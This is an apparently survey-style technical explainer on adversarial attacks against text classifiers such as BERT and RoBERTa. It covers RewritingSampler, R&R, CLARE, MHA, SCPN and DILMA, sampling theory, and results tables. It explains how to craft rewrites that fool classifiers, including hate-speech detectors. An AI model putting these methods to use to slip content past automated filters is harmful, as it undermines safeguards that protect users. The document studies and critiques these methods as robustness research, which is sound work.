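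The headline about Turkey shows how this can work. One possible route, with blocks of up to two pieces, is:

1. Turkey is put on track for EU membership
2. Turkey puts Turkey on track for EU membership
3. EU puts Turkey on track for EU membership
4. EU puts Turkey on track for full membership

The second sentence is odd, but it lets the sampler overwrite the first "Turkey" without losing the name. The third does the same for "EU". If the vectors of different words have a cosine of 0.3, as assumed earlier for this headline, all three new sentences have a similarity of about 0.97 or 0.98 to the original and would pass a threshold of 0.95. The main obstacle is that BERT may assign "Turkey puts Turkey" a very low probability.

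The attack lowers the threshold σ, allowing looser rewrites, only if closer ones fail to fool the classifier. On news and reviews, the sampler runs a first round with σ at 0.98 and, if no sentence succeeds, a second with σ at 0.95. For the entailment datasets, the two values are 0.95 and 0.90.

### Fine-tuning without the true class

Before attacking, Xu and colleagues fine-tune BERT on the dataset so that its suggestions resemble the texts in it. They fine-tune a separate model for each label, using all the texts except those with that label. To rewrite a World story from AG News, the sampler uses the model fine-tuned only on stories about sport, business and technology. This is meant to make misclassification more likely, since the replacement words come from the language of the other classes.

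However, the language of the other classes is often what makes a text belong to them. On a two-class dataset, the model for rewriting positive reviews is trained only on negative ones. Suppose it fills the gap in "the film is ___" with "bad" at a probability of 0.30 and "good" at 0.05. In a review with ten content words, swapping "good" for "bad" gives a similarity of about 0.96, on the same assumptions as before. The first round's threshold of 0.98 would block the swap, but the second round's threshold of 0.95 would allow it, and the sampler would then pick "bad" six times as often as "good". With twenty content words, the similarity is about 0.98, so the swap would pass even in the first round.

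Rewriting seems even more likely to change the correct label when that label is entailment. In that case, the sampler uses a model trained on pairs labelled neutral or contradiction and rewrites the hypothesis to resemble those in such pairs, so one of those labels may well be correct for the rewritten pair.

Researchers who generate extra training data have worked to prevent this effect. *Contextual Augmentation* (2018) points out that in the sentence "the actors are fantastic", a language model often gives high probability to "bad" or "terrible" in place of "fantastic". It therefore gives the language model the correct label along with the context. *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation* (2018) does the same with BERT. Both methods steer towards words that suit the correct label, the opposite of what RewritingSampler's fine-tuning does.

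The effect could be less harmful for topic classification. A sports story can use some business vocabulary and still be about sport, so a classifier that labels it as business because of those words makes a real error. But Xu and colleagues report no comparison with a language model fine-tuned on all the classes, so their results don't show how much of the attack's success depends on leaving one class out, or how many of the extra successes are rewrites whose correct label has changed.

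The group's later software uses a more cautious training method. Data to AI Lab's documentation page *fibber.metrics.bert_lm_utils module* describes a version that trains first on the whole dataset and then on the texts outside the true class. The library's introductory example uses ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, but the problem remains. In the example, which Data to AI Lab runs with the 2021 sampler, a review beginning "The Avengers is a good movie" produced a rewrite beginning "the avengers is a bad movie". The rewrite had a GloVe similarity of 0.97 and a perplexity only 1.16 times the original's, so it would pass even the stricter threat model. The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which looks like a successful attack, but negative is the correct label for the rewrite.

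### Is there a distribution behind the samples?

RewritingSampler adapts Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method for drawing random samples from a joint distribution (the probabilities of all combinations of several variables) when only one variable can be drawn at a time. A Gibbs sampler starts with any values for the variables, then repeatedly picks one variable and redraws it from its probabilities given the current values of the others. If those conditional probabilities all come from one joint distribution, the samples eventually follow it.

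Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, applied the method to BERT, with words as the variables. They started from a text made entirely of masks and repeatedly redrew the words at random positions, choosing from the 100 most likely words each time. Human judges rated the fluency of the results on a four-point scale, giving the base version of BERT an average of 2.65 and GPT, a left-to-right model of similar size, 2.80. BERT's sentences were much more varied, scoring about 10 on a measure of overlap between a model's sentences, compared with about 40 for GPT. For an attacker who needs many different rewrites, the added variety outweighs the small loss of fluency. RewritingSampler starts from a real sentence instead of masks and adds the enforcing distribution.

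To justify the procedure, Wang and Cho argued that BERT is a Markov random field. In this kind of model each sentence has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. They defined the sentence's score as the sum of the scores that BERT gives to its words, masking each word in turn:

p(X) ∝ exp( s₁(X) + s₂(X) + … + s_T(X) )

They then reasoned that when one word changes, only that word's term in the sum matters. If so, BERT's ordinary predictions for a masked position would be the correct conditional probabilities, and Gibbs sampling would work.

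But each word is also part of the context for all the others, so changing it changes every term. In the blog post *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak*, Cho credited three colleagues at New York University with finding the error and took the blame himself. He wrote that BERT gives a probability for each word given the others, but there may be no joint distribution from which those probabilities follow. Sampling correctly from the distribution in the formula would be extremely slow. For one position in a ten-piece sentence, this would require trying each of the 30,000 candidates and recomputing the scores at the nine other positions, or about 270,000 runs of BERT instead of one.

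A model's conditional probabilities can contradict each other. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) illustrates this with an imagined language that has two words, a and b, and sentences of length two. A model predicts that the first word matches the second 99% of the time, but when it predicts the second word, it gives a and b equal chances whatever the first word is. These predictions are inconsistent because if the first word carries no information about the second, the second can't carry any about the first.

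Gibbs sampling still runs on such a model, but the result depends on the order of the updates. The two words match 99% of the time just after the sampler redraws the first word, and 50% of the time just after it redraws the second. If the sampler picks a position at random each time, the long-run figure is 74.5%, which differs from the rate implied by either set of predictions.

Such contradictions are possible because a masked model has more free numbers than a joint distribution over sentences. Young, Chen and You (2023) count the numbers that each kind of model can set freely in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*. With a vocabulary of V words and sentences of length L, a joint distribution has V^L − 1 free numbers, while a masked model's predictions for single words have L × (V^L − V^(L−1)). In the two-word language, the joint distribution has 3 and the masked model has 4. For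 a ten-piece sentence with BERT's vocabulary, the masked model has almost ten times as many as a joint distribution. A left-to-right model has exactly as many as a joint distribution, so its predictions can't contradict each other in this way.

Real masked language models make inconsistent predictions. In the sentence "Brown cats are the most common type of pets in America", "Brown cats" can be changed to "White dogs" one word at a time, via either "White cats" or "Brown dogs". At each change, the model's predictions give the probability of the new word relative to the old one. In a consistent model, multiplying these ratios along either route gives the same result, the probability of "White dogs" relative to "Brown cats".

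Young and colleagues used 7,431 such sets of word pairs to test RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT. They calculated one of the probabilities from the others and compared it with RoBERTa's output. The logarithms differed by about 0.8 on average, or a factor of 2.2. Sana and colleagues compared the two routes directly in five masked models, using 300 sets of replacements for each, and found average differences from 0.64 to 0.80. The large version of BERT was less consistent than the base version, so increasing a model's size evidently doesn't fix the problem. GPT-2, their left-to-right control, had a difference of exactly zero.

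Researchers have proposed other ways to interpret or repair these predictions. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) treats BERT as a dependency network, a collection of separately learned predictions that may conflict, and notes that one can still reconstruct a joint distribution from them. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) looks for the joint distribution that best fits the model's predictions, but only for pairs of words. This distribution sometimes predicted single words better than the original model did.

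More recent masked diffusion models generate whole texts by starting with masks and filling them in over several stages. *From Interface to Inference* (2026) traces their ability to fill masks in any order back to masked language modelling, including Wang and Cho's work. According to *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025), they differ from BERT mainly in their training, which varies the share of hidden words instead of keeping it fixed. *DUEL* (2026) reports that the same network produces a different distribution for each policy of choosing which masks to fill next. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) applies Gibbs sampling to large language models.

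### What the theory means for an attack

If BERT's predictions did fit a joint distribution π, RewritingSampler would have a simple interpretation. For a fixed σ, and leaving aside the protection of names, it would draw each sentence u with a probability proportional to:

π(u) · exp(−κ · max(0, σ − similarity(u, x)))

The sampler's intended target is BERT's distribution over ordinary text, restricted to sentences close to the original x. BERT's predictions for different masked words are not consistent with a single joint distribution, so the sampler follows some other distribution, which has no known formula.

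This hardly matters for finding adversarial examples. The attacker needs one sentence that fools the classifier and keeps its correct label, and such a sentence exposes a real error even if the sampler that produced it is flawed. A Gibbs sampler is usually run until its output no longer depends on its starting point, but without the anchor this would be harmful, because a rewrite unrelated to the original is useless. Sana and colleagues prove that a sampler like theirs eventually settles into a single stable distribution, wherever it starts, provided every word always has some chance of selection. This can take extremely long, since the text gets stuck for hundreds or thousands of steps at a time. In one of their tests, a 100-token text already made up mostly of exclamation marks tended to gain more of them.

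The theory matters more for the quality of the rewrites. When Goyal and colleagues used the uncorrected method for translation, with a masked model trained for the task, the output got worse the longer the sampler ran. It averaged 9.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while a corrected sampler that could reject bad proposals averaged 24.7. They sampled from the model's full range of predictions, whereas Wang and Cho had kept only the 100 most likely words. Lowering the chance of improbable words greatly improved the uncorrected method, but the method then rarely changed any words.

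Rewriting a news story has the same problem. Suppose 2% of BERT's probability at each position goes to words that don't fit. One sweep through a 54-token story would then introduce about one bad word, and BERT would use that word as context for later predictions. The enforcing distribution doesn't correct such errors because it measures meaning, not grammar. RewritingSampler relies on the final perplexity filter to remove them.

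The missing distribution also limits what an experimenter can conclude from the samples. A classifier that mislabels 5% of a sampler's rewrites would not necessarily mislabel 5% of the paraphrases people might write. The figure depends on the classifier and on the sampler's update order, block size and run length.

### The 2020 experiments

The table gives the after-attack accuracy, in per cent, that Xu and colleagues measured on BERT classifiers, counting only the sentences that satisfied their threat model. The starting accuracy for AG News comes from Xu and Veeramachaneni, who attacked the same kind of classifier.

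| Dataset | Before attack | Strict: TextFooler | Strict: RewritingSampler | Loose: TextFooler | Loose: RewritingSampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.2 | 84.0 | 76.8 | 66.7 | 49.3 |
| MR | 86 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 38.7 | 26.9 |
| Yelp | 97.0 | 49.1 | 23.5 | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| IMDB | 90.9 | 26.7 | 22.2 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 78.4 | 48.4 | 49.2 | 40.8 |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 85.1 | 64.6 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 24.2 |
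| MNLI, new genres | 83.7 | 61.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 | 19.1 |

RewritingSampler was ahead in 13 of the 14 comparisons. TextFooler led only on MR under the strict setting, by 0.6 points, or about six reviews in a test set of 1,000. The largest gaps were on Yelp, SNLI and MNLI under the strict setting. On SNLI, RewritingSampler succeeded on about 46% of the pairs that the classifier had labelled correctly, compared with about 12% for TextFooler. On IMDB the two attacks were close under both settings.

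The near tie on MR makes sense because its reviews are short. A single unrelated word can break the 0.95 limit, which leaves little room for anything except the near-synonyms TextFooler specialises in. When the limit drops to 0.90, RewritingSampler leads by almost 12 points.

The AG News figures come from different block sizes. RewritingSampler's best strict result used single pieces, and its best loose result used blocks of five.

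| Attack on AG News | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.0 | 66.7 |
| RewritingSampler, single pieces | 76.8 | 55.6 |
| RewritingSampler, blocks of 3 | 78.7 | 49.6 |
| RewritingSampler, blocks of 5 | 81.5 | 49.3 |

Larger blocks change more of the text, which helps the attack when the filter allows big changes and hurts it otherwise. Picking the best size after seeing the results somewhat overstates the attack's performance, but every size beat TextFooler under both settings.

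The sampler was slow on long texts. The computation for one run of BERT grows with the square of the text's length, and a sweep needs one run per piece, so the computation for a sweep grows with the cube. An average IMDB review is between five and six times as long as an AG News story and takes about 180 times as much computation to sweep. The researchers therefore ran 50 sweeps per round on AG News and MR, but only three on Yelp and IMDB. To compensate on those two datasets, they also tested intermediate sentences, one every ten steps, though neighbouring ones differ in only a few words. On a graphics card of the time, three sweeps of a 50-piece text took one second, so the full 100 sweeps took about half a minute.

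### How fair was the comparison?

Xu and colleagues give two reasons for RewritingSampler's lead. It can produce a wider variety of sentences, and it weighs meaning and fluency together when choosing each word, whereas TextFooler chooses words by meaning and then filters for grammar. Both are real advantages, but the experiment also favoured RewritingSampler in other ways.

RewritingSampler guides its sampling with nearly the same similarity measure that the filter applies. The only difference is that the sampler uses the approximate piece vectors, while the filter uses the real GloVe vectors. The sampler's second-round threshold matches the strict filter's, at 0.95 on news and reviews and 0.90 on the entailment datasets.

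TextFooler could not account for the filter. It stops at the first swap that flips the label, even if an additional or different swap would have produced a sentence that also passes. The perplexity limit hurts it most on AG News, where Xu and Veeramachaneni found that 48% of its adversarial examples had more than five times the perplexity of the original. Even the loose setting would discard all of these. A fairer test would build the filter into both searches, so that each attack could continue until it found a sentence that passed.

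RewritingSampler also benefits from making more attempts. On AG News and MR, it produces up to 100 rewrites of each text and needs only one to succeed, while TextFooler submits a single finished sentence. If each rewrite had an independent 1 in 500 chance of success, 100 rewrites would succeed on about 18% of texts, which is roughly RewritingSampler's actual success rate on AG News under the strict setting. Successive rewrites resemble each other, so 100 of them help less than 100 independent attempts would, but the advantage is still large. It can't fully explain the results on SNLI and MNLI, where the sampler had only 20 sweeps and won by some of the widest margins.

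RewritingSampler's 100 rewrites require fewer queries to the classifier than the 166 per review that TextFooler needed in its own tests on MR. RewritingSampler also needs only the classifier's label for each rewrite, while TextFooler uses confidence scores to decide which words to change. However, RewritingSampler fine-tunes its language models on the classifier's labelled training data (120,000 stories for AG News), which an outside attacker would rarely have. TextFooler doesn't need this data.

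The filter may account for much of the lead on long reviews. When Xu and Veeramachaneni later compared their improved sampler with TextFooler without imposing a common threat model, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 4.4% on Yelp and 6.3% on IMDB, while the better of the sampler's two versions reduced it to 9.8% on each. The sampler's rewrites were more predictable, with perplexities about 1.1 to 1.2 times the originals', compared with 2.5 to 2.8 times for TextFooler. Which attack is stronger on these datasets therefore depends on how predictable the experimenter requires the rewrites to be.

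## Accepting, rejecting and undoing changes

RewritingSampler accepts every word it draws, even when all the candidates are bad. It also draws words without checking whether they bring the classifier closer to a mistake.

In 2021, Xu and Veeramachaneni added a step that scores the whole candidate sentence and either accepts it or keeps the old one. The last revision of their paper, from October 2022, has two more authors and a new title, *R&R*, short for Rewrite and Rollback. Rollback is a further step that undoes changes the attack does not need.

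### Metropolis-Hastings sampling

The idea of proposing a change and then deciding whether to keep it comes from Metropolis-Hastings sampling. This is a standard way to sample from a distribution π when one can compare the probabilities of two items but can't draw from π directly. Each step proposes moving from the current sentence x to a new sentence x′, with probability g(x′ | x), and accepts the move with probability:

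min( 1, [π(x′) / π(x)] × [g(x | x′) / g(x′ | x)] )

The first ratio favours sentences that are more probable under π. The second corrects for bias in the proposals, so that the sampler doesn't visit a sentence too often because the program often proposes it. If the program rejects the move, the sentence stays unchanged for that step. The Gibbs sampling behind RewritingSampler is a special case, in which the program draws each replacement from the exact conditional probabilities under π and so never needs to reject one.

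Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *CGMH*, used the method to paraphrase sentences without training on any examples of paraphrases. Their target was:

π(x) ∝ probability of x under a language model × match between x and the original

At each step, the program picks a word and, with equal chances, replaces it, deletes it or inserts a new one. The language model works from left to right, so the probabilities in the target belong to a single consistent distribution, unlike BERT's. This is slow because the program has to compute a new sentence probability for every word it considers, so it first discards words that fit poorly with the text before or after the gap.

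One run turned "what movie do you like most" into "which movie do you think is the best" in six changes:

1. which movie do you like most
2. which movie do you like
3. which movie do you like best
4. which movie do you think best
5. which movie do you think the best
6. which movie do you think is the best

The fourth and fifth sentences are worse English than the third, so a program that accepted only improvements would probably have stopped at "which movie do you like best". Metropolis-Hastings can reach the last sentence because it sometimes accepts a change that makes the sentence worse.

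In the same version of the program, the sampler still accepted only 10.8% of insertions and 2.9% of deletions, since adding or removing a word usually spoils a sentence. It accepted every replacement, because replacements are Gibbs steps.

The paraphrases overlapped with human-written ones about as much as paraphrases from some models trained on 50,000 to 100,000 example pairs, but several changed the meaning. For example, "How should i control my emotion" became "how do i control my anger", and a question about "my dogs" became one about "some dogs".

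Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, turned the method into an attack called MHA. They kept the language model but replaced the match with the original by the classifier's probability for a wrong label:

π(x) ∝ probability of x under a language model × classifier's probability for a wrong label

Their baseline was GeneticAttack.

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Perplexity | Classifier queries |
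|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Genetic | 98.7% | 421 | 1,428 |
| IMDB | MHA, black-box | 98.7% | 386 | 1,372 |
| SNLI | Genetic | 76.8% | 834 | 972 |
| SNLI | MHA, black-box | 86.6% | 359 | 682 |

This target doesn't require a rewrite to keep the original meaning. One SNLI premise describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the hypothesis "a male has a device near his mouth" follows from it. MHA changed the hypothesis to "a man has a device near his car", and the classifier correctly changed its answer from entailment to neutral, since the premise doesn't mention a car. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest limiting how far a new word may differ from the old one.

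On IMDB, the attack was barred from changing sentiment words such as "great" or negations such as "not". Three volunteers then labelled 40 of the altered reviews, and 99.2% of the black-box attack's examples were real errors by the classifier. This restriction depends on knowing in advance which words determine the label, which is much easier for film reviews than for entailment.

A white-box version of MHA, which uses the classifier's gradients to choose words, had the lowest perplexity on SNLI (332). But volunteers who ranked 20 examples found its sentences less fluent than those from the other two attacks. The sample is tiny, but this is another case where perplexity didn't match readers' judgments.

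### One decision in Rewrite and Rollback

R&R combines the concerns of CGMH and MHA in one critique score, which covers fluency, similarity and the classifier's response. The attack repeats these steps:

1. Choose a short run of words at random and remove it.
2. Put in the same number of masks, or one more, or one fewer.
3. Fill the masks with words from a masked language model, using an enforcing distribution to favour words that preserve the meaning.
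4. Compute the critique score of the resulting sentence.
5. Accept the new sentence with probability min(1, exp(new score − current score)). Otherwise keep the current one.
6. From time to time, undo edits that the misclassification doesn't need.

The second step removes a limitation of RewritingSampler, whose rewrites always had as many word-pieces as the original. With the weights that Xu and colleagues chose, the critique score is:

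C = 5 · min(0, 1 − r) + 20 · min(0, s − 0.95) + 2 · min(0, m)

Here r is the rewrite's perplexity divided by the original's, and s is the similarity of the two sentences. The margin, m, is the classifier's score for the highest-scoring wrong label minus its score for the correct one, so it is negative when the classifier is right. Each term is at most zero, so the maximum score is 0. A rewrite gets this score if it is as predictable as the original, has a similarity of at least 0.95 and fools the classifier.

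Suppose the original sentence has a margin of −1.5. The table shows the score of a candidate that is slightly less fluent and slightly too different in meaning, first with an improved margin and then without.

| Sentence | r | s | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.5 | 0 − 0 − 3.0 = −3.0 |
| Candidate, better margin | 1.1 | 0.93 | −0.8 | −0.5 − 0.4 − 1.6 = −2.5 |
| Candidate, same margin | 1.1 | 0.93 | −1.5 | −0.5 − 0.4 − 3.0 = −3.9 |

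The first candidate raises the score by 0.5, so the program always accepts it. The second lowers the score by 0.9, and the program accepts it with probability e^(−0.9), or about 41%. Sometimes accepting a lower score matters because a change that doesn't affect the classifier by itself may allow a later one that does.

The weights make a 20% rise in perplexity, a drop in similarity of 0.05 below the threshold, and a fall of 0.5 in the margin each count for one point. The penalty for low similarity is far milder than the one RewritingSampler applied to individual words. There, missing the threshold by 0.02 divided a word's weight by about 500 million, whereas here it multiplies the chance of acceptance by at least 0.67. The sentence's similarity can therefore fall below the threshold during the search and recover later.

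The score also makes it possible to reject gross errors, but how often it does so depends on the length of the text. Take the earlier example of an error that makes one word-piece 100 million times less probable. If nothing else changes and the text starts at the original's perplexity, the chances are:

| Text | Perplexity ratio after the error | Points lost | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
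| SNLI hypothesis | 10 | 45 | almost 0% |
| MR review | 2.15 | 5.75 | 0.3% |
| AG News story | 1.41 | 2.05 | 13% |
| Yelp review | 1.11 | 0.55 | 58% |
| IMDB review | 1.06 | 0.30 | 74% |

The rule works well in short texts, but in a full-length film review the program would accept a glaring error about three times out of four. A later step might replace the error.

The classifier's term creates a different risk, because it draws the search towards changes that reverse the correct label. Changing "This movie is so good" to "This movie is so bad", with a similarity of 0.90 under the Universal Sentence Encoder, would lose one point for similarity but gain six if it moved the margin from −3 to above zero. Only the similarity requirement counts against such changes. A firm limit of 0.95 would reject the swap in this short sentence, but perhaps not in a long review.

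### The missing correction

The acceptance rule in step 5 is Metropolis-Hastings with π proportional to exp(C), except that R&R omits the second ratio, which corrects for biased proposals. This omission has an effect even with one gap and two candidate words. Suppose the masked language model proposes "film" 80% of the time and "picture" 20% of the time, and the two resulting sentences have the same critique score.

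With the correction, the program always accepts a move from "film" to "picture". It accepts a quarter of the proposed moves from "picture" to "film", because 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The two words then appear equally often, which matches their equal scores. Without the correction, the program accepts every proposal and the sentence contains "film" 80% of the time.

In general, for one gap and a fixed set of proposals, the uncorrected rule samples each sentence in proportion to:

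proposal probability × exp(C)

The masked language model's probabilities therefore still influence the result. This is partly useful, since the words it rates as likely tend to fit. But fluency is counted twice, in the proposals and in the perplexity, and so is meaning, in the enforcing distribution and in the similarity term. With more than one gap, even this formula is approximate, because a masked model's predictions are inconsistent.

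As with RewritingSampler, it matters little to an attacker that R&R no longer samples from the exact distribution. R&R is better understood as a search that usually moves to higher scores and occasionally to lower ones.

### CLARE and the reported success rates

The main baseline for R&R was CLARE, which takes the opposite approach to choosing changes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, designed it to pick the most damaging edit available at every point. At each position in the text, CLARE considers three actions:

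- Replace the word with another.
- Insert a new word after it.
- Merge it with the next word, so that one word takes the place of two.

CLARE gets candidate words from a compressed version of RoBERTa, a masked language model. It discards any word to which the model gives too low a probability, and any that lowers the sentence's similarity to the original below a minimum. It then picks the remaining word that most reduces the classifier's probability for the correct label. CLARE works out the best action for every position in advance, then applies these actions in order, starting with the most damaging, until the label changes, and never undoes one.

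Inserting one word can change a classifier's answer. In the premise of one MNLI example, a character snaps her fingers and says a word, "but nothing happened". The hypothesis is that she became frustrated when the spell didn't work. CLARE changed the premise to "but nothing unexpected happened", and the classifier's answer changed from neutral to contradiction.

Li and colleagues also removed CLARE's parts one at a time on AG News. The original texts had an average perplexity of 62.8.

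| Version of CLARE | Success | Perplexity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.1% | 86.0 | 0.76 |
| Replacements only | 66.7% | 85.6 | 0.72 |
| Insertions only | 68.1% | 93.1 | 0.74 |
| Merges only | 47.2% | 95.3 | 0.79 |
| No minimum similarity | 82.4% | 86.8 | 0.70 |
| No minimum word probability | 95.7% | 162.8 | 0.61 |

Letting the text change length helped, which supports R&R's decision to allow one mask more or fewer. In the last two rows, dropping the requirement that words fit their context surprisingly lowered similarity more than dropping the similarity requirement itself, perhaps because words that don't fit a sentence usually don't preserve its meaning.

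CLARE's 79.1% came with an average similarity of only 0.76. Xu and colleagues required a similarity of 0.95 when they compared the attacks on BERT classifiers. Besides AG News and MR, they used TREC, a set of short questions sorted by type of answer.

| Dataset | CLARE | R&R |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 28.8% | 54.1% |
| MR | 48.4% | 63.4% |
| TREC | 2.5% | 10.8% |

R&R found considerably more adversarial examples on all three.

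Part of R&R's advantage comes from its search. CLARE commits to the edits with the largest immediate effect, even if another combination would have fooled the classifier while preserving more similarity. R&R can try changes that have no immediate effect and reject changes that reduce similarity too much. But its critique score is also built around the same 0.95 similarity threshold that determines which examples count. CLARE also has an adjustable minimum similarity, so this comparison is probably fairer than the earlier one between RewritingSampler and TextFooler.

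### What the raters found

Xu and colleagues had people rate 100 sentences per method, with two raters for each sentence. The raters judged, among other things, whether the original label still fit the rewrite. For R&R, the share of matching labels was 0.99 on AG News, 0.85 on MR and 0.76 on the hate-speech dataset.

On MR, raters judged the sentiment differently from the dataset in about 15% of R&R's apparent successes. MR has only two labels, so the classifier's new answer was right in those cases, according to the raters. If the rated sentences are typical of the attack's output, the success rate falls from 63.4% to about 54%.

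TextFooler did better on this measure, scoring 0.92 on MR. With 100 sentences per method, the seven-point gap could be chance, but a plausible explanation is that R&R relies on a masked language model, which suggests many antonyms. Substituting an antonym is often the quickest way to change a sentiment classifier's label.

The hate speech figure of 0.76 is worse, since about a quarter of the rewrites did not match their original label. Some of those mismatches may have been in the dataset already, because people often disagree about what counts as hateful. There is no way to tell how many without ratings of the unaltered posts.

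CLARE's evaluation shows why such a baseline matters. Li and colleagues asked crowd workers to label AG News texts and compared their answers with the dataset's labels. The answers matched for only 71% of the unaltered stories, compared with 70.1% of TextFooler's rewrites and 68.0% of CLARE's. The researchers attribute the low agreement to overlapping categories, such as Business and Science/Technology. The crowd workers disagreed with the labels of unaltered stories far more often than R&R's raters disagreed with those of rewritten ones. This difference must come largely from how the two groups collected their ratings, so R&R's 0.99 isn't evidence that it preserves labels better than CLARE.

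### Why the edits stay small

R&R's rewriting step can replace a run of words with a different number of words, repeat this anywhere in the sentence, and pass through awkward intermediate versions. In principle, it could restructure a sentence as thoroughly as RewritingSampler could. In practice, the similarity threshold and the rollback both make such restructuring less likely.

A threshold of 0.95 leaves little room for rewording a short text, which may be why both attacks did badly on TREC's short questions.

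Rollback undoes more of the rewriting. Suppose R&R had changed "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" to "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", and the classifier's prediction had switched from World to Business. Rollback might restore the opening, giving "Turkey is put on track for full membership". If the classifier still predicted Business, R&R would keep this version. The change to the active voice would be lost, leaving only a one-word substitution of "full" for "EU".

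Rolling back unneeded edits brings the final text closer to the original, which helps when the attack has found a real classifier error but not when it has reversed the meaning. If the classifier changed its answer because "good" became "bad", a rollback would undo every other edit and keep that one. The similarity score would rise as the harmless edits disappeared, so a rewrite with the wrong meaning could pass a threshold that it failed before.

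Xu and colleagues group R&R with word-level attacks. The work began with rewriting whole sentences but produced a method that makes a few well-chosen edits, so its higher success rates are evidence about that kind of attack.

Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, criticise MHA for having no way to reduce the share of words it changes. Their attack has two parts. The first chooses how many words to change, which ones, and what to replace them with. It uses reversible jump sampling, which extends Metropolis-Hastings to problems where the number of variables can change. The second part proposes restoring some of the original words, uses an acceptance probability to decide whether to keep the restored version, and then adjusts the remaining substitutes so that the attack still works.

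The second part closely resembles R&R's rollback, except that chance partly determines which restorations survive. In an example from Ni and colleagues, a classifier correctly labels "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers" as negative. Their attack changes "because" to "as", and the classifier labels the result positive.

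## Other ways to rewrite a whole sentence

R&R builds a rewrite from small edits and scores each one. Other generators write a whole new sentence at once, so they need another way to keep its meaning and grammar acceptable. They can learn from good paraphrases, filter the finished sentences, or penalize bad ones in the score that guides the search.

### Paraphrasing without the classifier's help

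The simplest approach is to write paraphrases first and then test them on the classifier. Back-translation does this with two translation programs, one that translates the sentence from English into another language, such as Czech, and one that translates it back. Unless the results are filtered afterwards, preserving the meaning depends entirely on the quality of the translations.

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, found that back-translation mostly swaps words and tends to keep the original syntax. For example, it changed "every nanosecond of" in a review to "each nanosecond from". To get bigger changes in structure, they built a network called SCPN, which takes a sentence and a description of the structure its paraphrase should have.

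They trained it as follows:

1. Collect over 50 million pairs of English sentences, each consisting of an original and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart.
2. Run a parser over the sentences to get the grammatical structure of each.
3. Train the network to produce one sentence of a pair when given the other sentence and the structure of the one it has to produce.

The user can supply a template with just the top two levels of the parse, and a second network fills in the rest. For example, the template for "She drove home." is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.

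In one successful attack, SCPN turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The classifier recognised the original as negative but labelled the paraphrase positive. The paraphrase changes the word order but keeps almost every word, so an attack that only swaps synonyms would not have found this error.

Some templates don't suit the sentence. With a question template, SCPN rewrote "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" as "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" Iyyer and colleagues therefore discard outputs that share too few word sequences with the original, or whose sentence vectors have a similarity below 0.7. Crowd workers rated 100 of the remaining pairs and still judged that 18% weren't paraphrases and another 19% were ungrammatical. The rates for back-translation were similar, at 18% and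 17%.

The researchers then gave each generator ten attempts per text. A text counts as broken if the classifier labels the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly. SST consists of film reviews, and SICK is an entailment dataset of short, simple sentences.

| Dataset | Generator | Texts broken | Rewrites that kept their label, according to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% |
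| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |

Multiplying the two percentages gives a rough estimate of the real errors on SST, 32% for SCPN and 14% for back-translation. Changing the syntax therefore exposed many errors that rewording alone did not. However, the classifiers were recurrent networks designed in 2015, and newer classifiers may handle unusual syntax better.

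Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed a more predictable method in 2018, using rules that should preserve meaning wherever they apply. One rule might contract "what is" to "what's". People can inspect a rule once and apply it to thousands of sentences, but *From Insight to Exploit* criticises such attacks for their limited variety and the effort needed to update them.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) searched for rewrites in a latent space, where each sentence corresponds to a list of numbers and nearby lists should produce similar sentences. Their attack shifts the original sentence's numbers slightly, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to turn the result back into text, and repeats this until the classifier gives a wrong label. It uses the classifier's label to decide when to stop, but not to choose the next shift. Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box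 Sentence-level Attacks*, suggest that GANs are unstable, so a slight shift can change the meaning drastically.

Style transfer rewrites a text in another style, such as that of a poem or a tweet. Qi and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers with an existing style-transfer model. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* notes that they didn't fine-tune the model for this purpose. Changing the style can leave a text's topic and sentiment intact, but not a label that depends on style.

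### Tuning a masked model for each sentence

All of these generators would write the same candidates whatever classifier they were attacking. DILMA, from Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021), in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, instead adjusts its generator to produce errors. Like RewritingSampler, it draws words from a masked language model, but it also retunes part of that model for each sentence it attacks. The tuning minimises:

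loss = β · (1 − D)² − log(1 − C)

C is the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct label, so the second term shrinks as this probability falls. D is the estimated number of words that differ between the two sentences, and β sets the weight of the term containing D. That term is zero when exactly one word has changed. A true word count has no gradient to guide the tuning, so a separate neural network estimates the count.

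DILMA computes C with a substitute classifier, a recurrent network that Fursov and colleagues trained on half of the labelled data, so it doesn't need access to the real target, a fine-tuned RoBERTa. It relies on the two classifiers making similar mistakes.

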